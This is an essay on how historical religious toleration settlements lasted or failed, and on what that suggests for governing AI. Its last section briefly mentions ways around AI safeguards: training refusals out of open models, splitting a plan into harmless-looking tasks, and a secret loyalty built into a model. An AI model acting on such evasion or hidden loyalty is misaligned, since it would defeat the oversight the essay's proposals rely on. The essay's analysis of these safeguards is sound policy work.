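The English Toleration Act of 1689 looks much less impressive than the Edict of Nantes or the Peace of Westphalia. Its text, reproduced in the digital edition Religiöse Friedenswahrung und Friedensstiftung in Europa, never uses the word "toleration". The Act left the laws against dissent in force and only exempted some people from the penalties.

To qualify for protection under England's Toleration Act of 1689, dissenters had to swear loyalty to the monarchs and reject the Catholic doctrine of communion. Ministers also had to accept 35 of the Church of England's Thirty-Nine Articles and most of another. Baptist ministers could leave out the part on infant baptism, and Quakers, who refused to swear oaths, could make a declaration instead. Congregations had to register their meeting places and keep the doors unlocked during services. Everyone still owed tithes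 to the established church and had to attend worship somewhere on Sundays. The Act excluded Catholics and anyone who denied the Trinity. Holders of public office still had to take communion in the Church of England.

But the Act did give registered congregations the same protection from disturbance as a parish church. Anyone who maliciously disrupted a service in either could be fined £20. Registration also gave magistrates a list of lawful chapels, and it would have been awkward to treat their congregations as criminals.

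Parliament could have repealed these protections by an ordinary vote, and for a while it seemed to be moving that way. In 1711 it set penalties for officials who went to dissenting chapels. In 1714 it passed the Schism Act, which would have closed most dissenting schools, but Queen Anne died on the day it was due to take effect. Her successor, George I, relied on the Whigs, the party most dissenters supported. His government did not enforce the act, and Parliament repealed both laws in 1719.

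After that, Parliament gradually relaxed the laws against dissenters. It stopped requiring dissenting ministers to accept the Thirty-Nine Articles in 1779, legalised Catholic worship in 1791 and extended toleration to people who denied the Trinity in 1813. In 1828 it abolished the requirement that holders of public office take Anglican communion, and in 1829 it let Catholics sit in Parliament. The public was sometimes less tolerant than Parliament. In 1780 a crowd demanding the repeal of a small concession to Catholics rioted in London for a week, and about 300 people died, but Parliament refused.

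In 1829, ministers feared a rebellion in Ireland, where Catholic voters had elected a man who couldn't legally take his seat. Parliament allowed Catholics to sit as members, but it also raised the property qualification for voting in Irish counties, which cut the number of voters there from about 216,000 to 37,000.

### Virginia and the First Amendment

Virginia had an established Anglican church until the Revolution, and its magistrates jailed dozens of Baptist preachers in the years before independence. In 1784 Patrick Henry proposed a tax to support Christian teachers that would let each taxpayer choose the denomination. James Madison organised the opposition, and about 11,000 people signed petitions against the tax. The legislature dropped it and in January 1786 passed Thomas Jefferson's Statute for Religious Freedom instead. Under the statute, nobody had to attend or pay for any worship,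 and religious opinions could not affect anyone's civil rights.

In the final section of the Virginia statute, the legislators admitted, as no French king did, that they had no power to bind later assemblies. They therefore could not declare the law irrevocable, and said only that repealing it would be "an infringement of natural right". The law is still in force, and in 1830 Virginia added its main terms to the state constitution, where an ordinary vote of the legislature could not remove them.

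The First Amendment, ratified in 1791, is harder to repeal. It forbids Congress to establish a religion or prohibit the free exercise of one. Changing it would normally take two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, so thirteen of the fifty states can block a repeal. But five of the nine Supreme Court justices can narrow the right without changing the text.

At first the First Amendment bound only the federal government. Some of its supporters came from states with established churches and wanted Congress to leave those churches alone. In 1845 the Supreme Court confirmed that the Constitution did not protect people's religious liberty against their own states. The Court began applying the amendment's religious protections to the states only in 1940. Until then, states could decide when to drop their own religious restrictions. New Hampshire, for example, required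 legislators to be Protestant until 1877.

The end of Massachusetts's religious establishment suggests why established churches fell without a federal order. Each town taxed its residents to support a minister, usually a Congregationalist. In the early nineteenth century, many Congregationalists became Unitarians, who rejected the Trinity. In 1820 the state's highest court let the voters of a parish keep the church property even if most of the church's members had left in protest. Orthodox Congregationalists were now paying for ministers they considered heretics. They joined the Baptists and others who had always opposed the tax, and in 1833 voters abolished it by about ten to one.

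Even the federal government ignored the First Amendment when the victims had little power. In 1883, when most Native Americans couldn't vote, it banned several of their religious ceremonies on reservations, and it didn't lift the ban until the 1930s.

### Poland, the Dutch Republic and the Ottoman Empire

The Warsaw Confederation of 1573 was a promise among Polish and Lithuanian nobles to keep the peace despite their religious differences. They were about to elect a king, and every king they elected had to swear to uphold it. It protected nobles much more clearly than peasants. It set no specific penalties, but the nobles had their own troops and dominated the Diet, or parliament.

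Poland's Warsaw Confederation of 1573 remained law for generations, but it stopped protecting religious dissenters. Kings gave the best offices to Catholics, and many Protestant noble families converted. By the middle of the seventeenth century, few Protestants remained in the upper house, where they had once held around half of the lay seats. In 1658 the Diet ordered Christians who denied the Trinity to convert or leave the country. In 1668 it made leaving the Catholic Church a crime, and in the eighteenth century it barred non-Catholics from becoming members of the Diet.

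The Dutch provinces promised dissenters less but kept the promise longer. Their treaty of union in 1579 declared that nobody should be investigated or persecuted for religion. But only the Reformed Church could worship in public. Catholics met in churches hidden behind the fronts of ordinary houses and often paid the local sheriff to ignore them. Enforcement varied from town to town. The arrangement lasted until 1796, when a revolutionary assembly gave all religions equal rights.

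In the Ottoman Empire, recognised communities of Christians and Jews, later known as millets, ran their own religious affairs and family courts under leaders who answered to the sultan. Historians doubt that this was a uniform system before the nineteenth century, but the general practice lasted about four hundred years. It protected groups but gave individuals little protection from their own leaders. In 1846 the Armenian patriarch in Constantinople expelled Armenians who had adopted Protestant beliefs. They lost access to marriage and burial, and many lost their livelihoods, because people outside any recognised community had almost no legal standing. Under British pressure, the government gave Protestants legal standing by recognising them as another community. Muslims who left Islam could face execution until the 1840s.

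### The settlements compared

The table puts the same questions to all nine settlements.

| Settlement | Who it protected | Who could revoke it | Force or votes of the protected | Who judged disputes | How long it held | How it ended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Augsburg, 1555 | Catholic and Lutheran rulers; most subjects could only leave | Emperor and Diet | Princes' armies | Imperial courts | 63 years | War |
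| Warsaw, 1573 | Mainly nobles | The Diet | Votes and private troops | Ordinary courts | 85 years until the first expulsion | The Diet removed rights one by one |
| Dutch Republic, 1579 | Private belief | The provinces | Numbers and money, but little office | Local magistrates | 217 years | Equal rights replaced it |
| Nantes, 1598 | Huguenots | The king | Fortified towns until 1629 | Special courts until 1679 | 87 years | The king revoked it |
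| Westphalia, 1648 | Three churches, mainly where they worshipped in 1624 | Emperor and both religious groups in the Diet | Princes' armies and a veto | Courts with judges from both sides | 158 years | The empire dissolved |
| Toleration Act, 1689 | Protestants who accepted the Trinity | Parliament | Votes, for those with property | Ordinary courts | 140 years until Catholics could enter Parliament | Broader rights replaced it |
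| Virginia, 1786 | Everyone | The legislature, until 1830 | Votes, for those who had them | State courts | Still in force | |
| First Amendment, 1791 | Everyone, but at first only against the federal government | Congress and three-quarters of the states | Votes, for those who had them | Federal courts | Still in force | |
| Ottoman communities | Recognised groups | The sultan | None at first, later foreign backing | Community courts for family matters | About 400 years | Legal reform, then the empire's collapse |

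Nine cases are far too few to identify why some settlements lasted by looking down the columns for what they share, because there are so many possible explanations. Suppose we considered six explanations and tossed a coin to decide whether each one applied to each settlement. The chance that at least one explanation would match seven or more of the nine outcomes would still be about 43%.

The cases aren't independent. The negotiators at Westphalia were repairing the Peace of Augsburg. English politicians passed the Toleration Act less than four years after Louis XIV revoked the Edict of Nantes, and Huguenot refugees in London reminded them what persecution looked like. Madison got Jefferson's statute passed in Virginia and then drafted the First Amendment. So it is more informative to examine what happened in each case when a protection disappeared or someone tried to use it.

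### Power of their own

Military power can protect a minority and also give the ruler a reason to crush it. The Huguenots' fortified towns were part of the reason for the wars that ended Huguenot control of them, because no king could be comfortable with subjects who had walls, garrisons and contacts in Madrid. The Huguenots later lost their courts, and then the Edict of Nantes itself. The edict lasted longer without the towns than with them, although the order of the losses makes it look as if the other protections had depended on force.

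A settlement that depends on the strength of the people it protects will also weaken if their numbers fall, as happened in Poland. The Protestant nobles there were as well armed as anyone, but the king never had to defeat them, because their children became Catholics.

Dissenters' votes seem to have provoked rulers less than their fortresses did. English dissenters were a small minority, but their votes mattered to the Whigs in some towns, and the Baptists and Presbyterians of Virginia could punish politicians at elections. This did not help people who couldn't vote, including most Native Americans.

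Whether a protection lasted may have depended on whether changing it required the consent of the people it protected, or of someone who needed them. Louis XIV could act alone, while in Germany neither religious group could change the rules without the other. England offers an unusually close comparison because kings tried to grant toleration there before Parliament did. Charles II suspended the laws against dissenters in 1672 but had to withdraw the suspension a year later. James II did the same in 1687, and his policy ended when he fled the country the next year. Parliament's statute of 1689 covered fewer people than James's policy had, but it lasted. Parliament had opposed the royal grants and supported its own, so who supported each measure mattered more than its legal form.

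The Ottoman communities don't fit this explanation. The sultan could have withdrawn their privileges at any time, but mostly he didn't. They paid a special tax and helped him govern, so he had his own long-lasting reasons to keep them.

### Guarantors, rival sects and the right to leave

Foreign guarantees of dissenters' rights have a poor record. Besides the French and Swedish guarantee, the clearest attempt was in Poland, where Russia and Prussia claimed to be protecting religious minorities. Russia forced the Diet to restore the minorities' rights in 1768. Catholic nobles rebelled, and in 1772 Russia, Prussia and Austria took about a third of the country. Foreign protection had made the minorities look like enemy agents, and some of them were. After 1685 a mostly Protestant alliance fought Louis XIV for nine years, but at the peace of 1697 he still refused to restore Protestant worship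 in France.

Guarantors within the same political system did better. The Protestant princes who defended the Palatine Calvinists had Catholic subjects they could punish in return, and they would have to deal with the same emperor the following year. This form of protection worked faster than military force, but it was unjust to the Catholics of Prussia, who had done nothing to the Calvinists in Heidelberg.

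Having more than two parties helps protect dissenters, as Smith and Madison expected, but only if the alliances keep shifting. The end of the Massachusetts church tax is the best example, because the largest denomination split and one half came to oppose the tax. Germany had three recognised churches, but Lutherans and Calvinists nearly always voted together, so in practice it had two parties, and its protections lasted anyway. Poland had Catholics, Lutherans, Calvinists, Orthodox Christians, Jews and several smaller groups, but this didn't save the Christians who denied the Trinity. Most other Protestants also regarded them as heretics and had kept them out of their alliance since 1570.

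A right to leave protects people more reliably than it protects their community. The Salzburgers who reached East Prussia could worship freely, but their archbishop had got what he wanted, which was to remove them from Salzburg. The right also helped them much less until somebody offered them a permanent home. Louis XIV forbade the Huguenots to leave because he thought their departure would hurt him. However, van der Linden reports that historians now consider the economic damage to France limited, since Catholics soon took over the trades that Huguenots had dominated. If so, the threat to leave gave the Huguenots less bargaining power than people later assumed.

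### Courts and habit

Courts helped dissenters in ordinary disputes. A Huguenot merchant could sue over an unpaid debt before judges who might not despise his religion, and German subjects could sue over rights that elsewhere were only favours. But the authority that promised a protection could often abolish the court that enforced it, as Louis XIV did. The German courts that balanced Catholic and Protestant judges lasted longer because neither side could remove the other's judges.

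Even independent judges can give way when a minority is unpopular. In 1940 the US Supreme Court ruled by eight to one that a school could expel two Jehovah's Witness children who refused to salute the flag. Attacks on Witnesses increased across the country, and mobs beat them and burned at least one of their meeting halls. The court did not reverse the decision until three years later, after two new judges had joined and three others had changed their minds.

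Habit is the hardest explanation to test, because any protection that lasts long enough will look like a habit. There is some evidence for it in England, where Parliament passed an act nearly every year after 1727 excusing officeholders who had missed the deadline for taking communion. For a century, this let some dissenters hold office without the law openly allowing it. When Parliament abolished the communion requirement, it was partly recognising what people were already used to. Local officials in eighteenth-century France also tolerated Protestants well before the crown did so in law.

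The French experience before 1685 is less encouraging. The Edict of Nantes ordered Catholics and Protestants to forget the wars and live together like brothers. They lived together for three generations, but van der Linden describes how each side taught its children about the massacres the other had committed. By the 1660s, people who had never seen the wars were demanding retribution for them. In Poland, the Warsaw Confederation had been in force for 85 years when the Diet voted for its first expulsion.

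## What safeguards for AI this history supports

Most settlements that lasted were ones a ruler couldn't change without the consent of the people they protected, or of someone who needed those people. Proposals for preventing an AI-enforced orthodoxy try to recreate that condition by other means. William MacAskill collects many of these proposals in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, but expects many to prove misguided.

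### Sharing control of AI systems

In the German Diet after 1648, neither religious group could change the rules on religion without the other's agreement. A government could put its AI systems under similar joint control. MacAskill suggests that armed forces get their AI from several providers, that more than one branch of government oversee that AI, and that AI companies have security strong enough to limit what even their senior executives can do.

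Suppose five public bodies each hold a key to a country's AI security forces, and a faction that wants to impose its creed has a 20% chance of capturing each one. If one key is enough to use the forces, the faction has a 67% chance of gaining control. If all five keys are needed, that chance falls to 0.03%, but the faction has a 67% chance of being able to block legitimate uses. Poland had a similar problem from 1652, when a single deputy first shut down a session of the Diet. If any three keys are enough, both risks are about 6%.

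These figures assume that the faction's success with one body doesn't affect its chances with the others. If all five relied on the same company's model, a secret loyalty built into that model could give the faction every key at once. Joint control also doesn't protect a minority that all the key-holders dislike, such as the Polish Christians who denied the Trinity.

Countries can share control too. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan have essential or nearly essential parts of the supply chain for advanced chips, and chip factories take a long time to build. MacAskill thinks this would give them substantial bargaining power early in a period of very rapid AI progress, much as Saxony's nobles had power over a Catholic ruler who needed them to approve his taxes. But that power would last only until the leading country could make its own chips, and capable AI might help it do so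 sooner. A country could also outgrow its rivals without attacking them, for example by using resources in space. The sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so MacAskill wants restrictions on claiming those resources.

He would prefer an international project to build superintelligence, even one limited to the United States and a few allies, or a national project with power widely spread inside the country. He acknowledges that either could become the hegemon its founders wanted to prevent.

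### A right to leave

The Salzburg Protestants had a legal right to emigrate, but it helped them little until Prussia offered them land. A right to leave is therefore useful only if people have somewhere to go and can take their children and property with them. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay on movements that reject compromise, recommends that democracies admit more highly skilled immigrants, partly because authoritarian states would lose people they need. This would help dissenting engineers but probably not farmers, and after AGI neither democracies nor authoritarian states would need the engineers.

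A stronger version would be an agreement among several countries to take in anyone who leaves because of their beliefs, whatever their skills, and never to send them back. This would only help people who could get out. The essay notes that the most oppressive regimes, including wartime Nazi Germany and modern North Korea, have prevented their people from leaving, and AI surveillance would make a border easier to close. Under a global hegemon, there would be no country outside its control to take people in.

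People may also need to leave an AI system without leaving their country. A law could require companies to let users move their records to a rival assistant, much as phone companies let customers keep their numbers. That would protect people from one company's creed, but not if every permitted assistant promoted the same one.

### Commitments that expire

MacAskill proposes that major new laws and institutions end after a fixed period, such as 20 years, unless someone renews them. Thomas Jefferson similarly wrote to Madison that every law "naturally expires at the end of 19 years", because the earth belongs to the living. Since AI could cause a great deal of change in 20 years, MacAskill suggests that a law could instead expire after computers have done a set amount of work.

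With an expiry date, a surveillance system's supporters must win a vote to keep it. Without one, its opponents must win a vote to end it. Suppose an assembly of 100 needs 51 votes to pass any law, and 45 members support the system, 45 oppose it, and 10 won't vote. Neither side can pass a law, so the system continues if it is permanent and ends if it has an expiry date.

MacAskill's example of success is Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members joined under interim agreements, and began negotiating permanent ones after five years, which took effect four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Temporary terms could also help persuade countries to join an AI project, because a country that is behind will be reluctant to accept a weak position permanently.

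Expiry dates work much better for government powers than for people's protections. The French king's promise of fortified towns to the Huguenots was temporary, so they had to keep asking him to extend it. From 1689 the English Parliament authorised military discipline only for short periods, usually a year, so a king who wanted a reliable army had to keep calling Parliament. An AI police system's authority could likewise be set to expire unless an elected body renewed it, while the rights of the people it watched would have no end date.

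Renewal can become routine. In 2008 the US Congress let intelligence agencies collect foreigners' messages from American companies under a law with an expiry date, and it renewed the law in 2012, 2018 and 2024. More seriously, a ruler could use the first term to become impossible to remove. If MacAskill is right about lock-in escape velocity, 20 years might be plenty of time. An expiry date also would not switch off AI systems that ignored it.

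### AI systems that refuse orders

Many dissenters in early modern Europe escaped punishment because a magistrate or neighbour didn't want to enforce the law. If AI systems replace these people, the closest substitute for that protection is an AI system that also refuses. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which the company uses to train its Claude models, compares Claude to a soldier who won't fire on peaceful protesters, and tells Claude not to help concentrate power illegitimately even if Anthropic asks. A ban on helping a group seize extreme and illegitimate control of society is also one of a few "hard constraints" that no instruction can override. In judging legitimacy, Claude should consider whether someone is gaining power by a fair process, can still be held to account, and is acting openly.

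OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) said that the company's models should never facilitate severe harms, including persecution and mass surveillance. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, including human agency and faithfulness to human intent (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

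OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that if OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of the social good, it would be settling moral questions on a very broad scale. This worry is reasonable, because if one company's AI did much of the world's work and refused whatever the company thought wrong, the company would have more control over people's conduct than most churches had. *Claude's Constitution and the trap of corporate AI ethics* makes the related criticism that Anthropic's document may work well enough that people stop asking who should write such rules.

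Religious history also shows how hard it is to specify what an AI system should refuse, because most persecution was legal. Louis XIV revoked the Edict of Nantes with an edict that his courts registered, and English magistrates who fined people for missing church were applying an act of Parliament. MacAskill suggests requiring AI to follow the law. This would help against coups, but a law-following AI would have collected those fines more reliably than the magistrates did. A rule that AI must refuse to help with persecution, even when it is legal, would work better here.

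Another drawback of a ban on helping anyone seize power is that it protects whoever already rules. The Toleration Act of 1689 followed an illegal seizure of power by William of Orange, who had invaded England the year before. AI systems with this rule would have refused to help him. In a country where AI already enforced an orthodoxy, they might refuse to help the people trying to overthrow it.

Refusals could also fail. In the announcement of its constitution, *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Anthropic accepts that Claude may not always live up to it. OpenAI likewise says that its models don't yet fully reflect its new rules, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026). Anthropic wrote its constitution for its general-access models, and some of its specialised models don't fully fit it. A ruler would probably want a specialised model, or could download an open one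 and train the refusals out of it. Plotters could also divide their plan into tasks that each look harmless.

Finally, the developer can change the rules. Mowshowitz argues in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that it is much too early to make Anthropic's document difficult to amend, since it is at best a second draft. He is probably right, but this means that the authority that granted the safeguard can also withdraw it, as with the Edict of Nantes. Laws requiring developers to publish their rules and let outsiders test whether their models follow them would at least make it harder to withdraw the safeguard secretly.

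### Verification instead of foreign guarantors

France and Sweden guaranteed the Peace of Westphalia but did not rescue the Salzburgers. Countries that signed an agreement on AI would depend less on a guarantor's goodwill if they could check on one another. MacAskill suggests tracking computing power and AI researchers. Inspectors can count chips and power stations, which take time to build, but better software is much harder to see. He doubts that laws to slow software development would be easy to enforce.

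He is more hopeful that countries would catch cheats, because rivals spy on each other. A country that expects its rival to find out has to consider how the rival will respond. Suppose two countries each gain 3 a year while both keep an agreement. If one cheats, it gains 5 in the first year, then 1 a year once the other has stopped cooperating. After three years it has 7, instead of the 9 it would have had by keeping the agreement. But if one year of cheating produced a lead that the rival could never close, the cheat might gain 5 every year and do better than if it had kept the agreement. So the rival has to detect the cheating before the lead becomes too large to close.

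Agreements about weapons and computing power are easier to verify than promises to tolerate dissent. An inspector who counts chips learns how powerful a state's AI could be, but not whether the police are using it to find heretics. Outside auditors could examine the police systems if the state let them in.

Detecting persecution also doesn't stop it. The Calvinists of the Palatinate got their church back because other princes retaliated quickly, so the countries doing the checking would need a way to retaliate, such as withholding chips or access to AI models. Verification would fail against a hegemon, which would have little reason to fear retaliation, and it wouldn't help a minority that all the signatories persecuted.

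### A truce or shared principles

All these safeguards need parties that are willing to keep them. The American philosopher John Rawls distinguished two reasons they might be willing. In what he called a modus vivendi, each side keeps the peace because it can't win. His example was toleration between Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century. Both still thought rulers should suppress heresy, so either would have ended toleration if it had become strong enough.

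In an overlapping consensus, people accept the same principles for different reasons, and would keep to them even if their side became dominant. A Baptist may support religious liberty because forced faith is worthless to God, a Catholic because the Second Vatican Council declared it a right, and an atheist because people should run their own lives.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) applies this idea to AI. Even someone who had discovered the true morality could not expect to persuade everyone else, so building it into powerful AI would impose it on people who disagreed. Gabriel therefore looks for principles that people with different beliefs could all accept. Human rights are a promising candidate because they have defenders in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions. But the rights with the widest support mainly forbid certain harms, so they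 give an AI system little guidance beyond avoiding those harms. Rights to goods such as health care would give more guidance but have less support.

Gabriel thinks it may be too early to speak of a consensus on AI. He cites a review of 84 ethical guidelines, which found that they converged on five principles, including privacy and fairness, but disagreed about what the principles meant and how to apply them. Companies wrote the largest share of the guidelines, and Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America had little part in them. A real consensus would have to include many cultures, give concrete guidance and keep people's support once they had seen it in practice. The history supports asking for more than an agreed text, since the Peace of Augsburg broke down even though its parties had agreed on one.

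He also considers Rawls's "veil of ignorance", which asks what rules people would choose if they didn't know their own beliefs or their place in society. He thinks they would want AI to be safe and might also want people to keep some control over it. Real negotiators do know their own beliefs and position, but governments can't yet be sure which of them will lead in AI, so any government that might end up weaker has a selfish reason to support protections for the weak now.

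A truce is easier to reach than agreement on a principle, and it can grow into one, as English toleration did over more than a century. AI may advance too quickly for that. A truce would also be least reliable after one party gained a decisive lead, so that party would need to have accepted the principle beforehand.

### Many local authorities

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome*, doubt that a society needs to agree on values. They think much research on AI alignment assumes that people with enough time, information and freedom from bias would eventually agree about ethics. They call this assumption the Axiom of Rational Convergence and compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace to get a different but equally consistent geometry. They instead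 start from the assumption that disagreement may never end. In their view, societies stay together through courts, legislatures and habits of compromise, which don't require people to share one another's beliefs.

One proposal is for AI systems to learn the norms of the setting they work in, and to keep adjusting as people approve or disapprove of what they do. Communities could adapt the systems to their own values, and users, developers, platforms and regulators would share authority over the systems. On this view, the main danger is that one group becomes powerful enough to dominate the rest.

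Religious history supports much of this. The Lutherans and Catholics of Biberach have shared a church for centuries by keeping to a timetable, without agreeing on doctrine. But local authorities can also oppress people in their own communities, as the Armenian patriarch did when he expelled Armenians with Protestant beliefs. Gabriel warned in 2020 that some oppressive practices have wide support where they occur, so AI may need limits that local opinion can't remove. Without them, an AI tutor could follow a strict community's norms perfectly by telling the elders whenever a child asks how to leave.

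Leibo and colleagues would require communities to respect "broader societal constraints", and the company that supplied the underlying model would keep basic safety rules in place. They also accept some widely shared prohibitions, such as those on war crimes, as practical rules rather than timeless truths. But their answer to the charge of relativism is mainly about preventing conflict between groups, and the child with the AI tutor has no group to fight for them.

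A guaranteed minimum of contact with outsiders and a safe way to leave would protect the child, but someone above the community would have to enforce them. If a single company or a world government did this, all the local authorities would depend on it. Several overlapping bodies would be safer, though they might disagree about the minimum.

### Whether toleration should be permanent

A future majority that could abolish the right to dissent could impose an orthodoxy and use AI to make it permanent. But if the right's founders made it impossible to abolish, they would be making one of their own values permanent, which might itself count as value lock-in.

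The case for making basic rights permanent is that they help people correct other mistakes. A tolerant society may be wrong about many things, but it has not silenced the critics most likely to notice. Germany's 1949 constitution applies this idea by forbidding any amendment that would abolish its basic principles of human dignity and democracy. Its drafters had seen the Nazis use legal powers to destroy the previous republic.

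The case against having AI enforce a permanent list of rights is that every generation's list has had serious faults. The Toleration Act excluded Catholics, and Locke would not have tolerated atheists. If Parliament had been able to build AI systems in 1689 to enforce the Act unchanged for ever, Catholics would still have no right to worship. The US Constitution protected the slave trade from amendment only until 1808, and Congress banned the import of slaves from the first day it could.

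In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) argues that we have almost no idea what the best future would look like, so committing to one vision now would be a great mistake. He would rather aim for "viatopia", a condition in which many moral views can flourish and many futures remain possible. But a society can keep its options open only by stopping people who would close them, so even viatopia seems to need some rule that is hard to repeal.

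One compromise is to make the right to dissent slow to repeal instead of impossible to repeal. Suppose repeal requires a vote in three successive parliaments, and an intolerant party has a 20% chance of winning each election. Its chance of winning three in a row is 0.8%. If it can rig the next two elections after winning the first, its chance is close to 20%, so the delay helps only if someone else runs the elections. Even a slow procedure will probably fail eventually, because small risks add up over centuries.

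A lost right can return, though, if the government that abolished it can change its mind or fall. French Protestants regained legal toleration about a century after losing it. The most important safeguard to entrench may therefore be a ban on irreversible enforcement. It would forbid governments to build AI systems that keep enforcing a law after its repeal, or that a successor couldn't switch off. Future majorities could still pass intolerant laws, but later ones could repeal them. The ban would itself be permanent, and someone would have to enforce it, but it would put much less beyond change than a permanent list of rights would.

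### Groups that reject compromise

Some groups would refuse even this. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* defines fanatics by their absolute certainty, their division of humanity into good and evil, and their willingness to use any means. They often treat their central values as sacred, so they see any concession as a betrayal.

This undermines one of the main arguments for sharing power. MacAskill argues that a country should prefer 80% of a very large pie to an 80% chance of the whole pie and a 20% chance of nothing. Most people would agree, because the last fifth would add little to their lives. But a group that values total victory at 100 and anything less at 0 would prefer the gamble, because it is worth 80 to them and the guaranteed share is worth 0.

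As evidence of how common such extreme values are, the essay reports a survey of 3,082 adults in six countries about eternal punishment. The analysis covers the 1,084 who met the inclusion criteria. For each statement, the table gives the share who agreed with it and also said both that the most evil people should suffer unbearable pain for ever and that at least 1% of humanity deserves this.

| Statement | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
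| --- | --- | --- |
| If hell didn't exist, we should create it | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| The world should have a system that makes deserving people suffer for ever | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system if I could | 7–11% | 16–23% |

These figures are alarming but have serious limits, most of which the essay acknowledges. The questions were abstract, the online samples weren't representative, and the translations may have differed in meaning. Many people gave inconsistent answers, and some may have rushed to get paid. The analysis left out about 65% of respondents, so the results depend heavily on who remained. If the question about how long the pain should last had ten options, someone answering at random would have met all three conditions about 4% of the time. Someone who always chose the last option would have met them every time.

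The survey's questions were also about punishment, not willingness to live under shared rules. Almost everyone who supported toleration in the seventeenth century believed in hell, so the results are weak evidence of how many people would reject a settlement, but they suggest that more than a handful of people hold extreme values. The essay separately estimates, mostly from polls about support for ideological violence, that 500 million to a billion people could count as fanatics, but it calls this figure highly uncertain. The number of fanatics may matter less than whether any of them control powerful AI.

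Excluding such groups has a bad record. England barred all Catholics from Parliament partly because a pope had claimed the power to depose its queen and a few Catholics had plotted against the crown, but most had not. Limits on conduct would be fairer. Any group could preach what it liked, but none could control AI weapons or police systems on its own. The essay similarly suggests that a future system of government could give everyone a voice and still restrict what they could do to others. It warns that trying to strip fanatics of all power, whatever the consequences, would itself risk conflict.

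Limits on conduct also reduce the danger that officials will persecute "fanatics" as they once persecuted "heretics". An official who could decide which groups were too fanatical to tolerate would have much the same power as an inquisitor. A court can more easily establish whether a group has built a weapon than whether its members are too certain of their beliefs, much as German judges found a date easier to apply than a doctrine.
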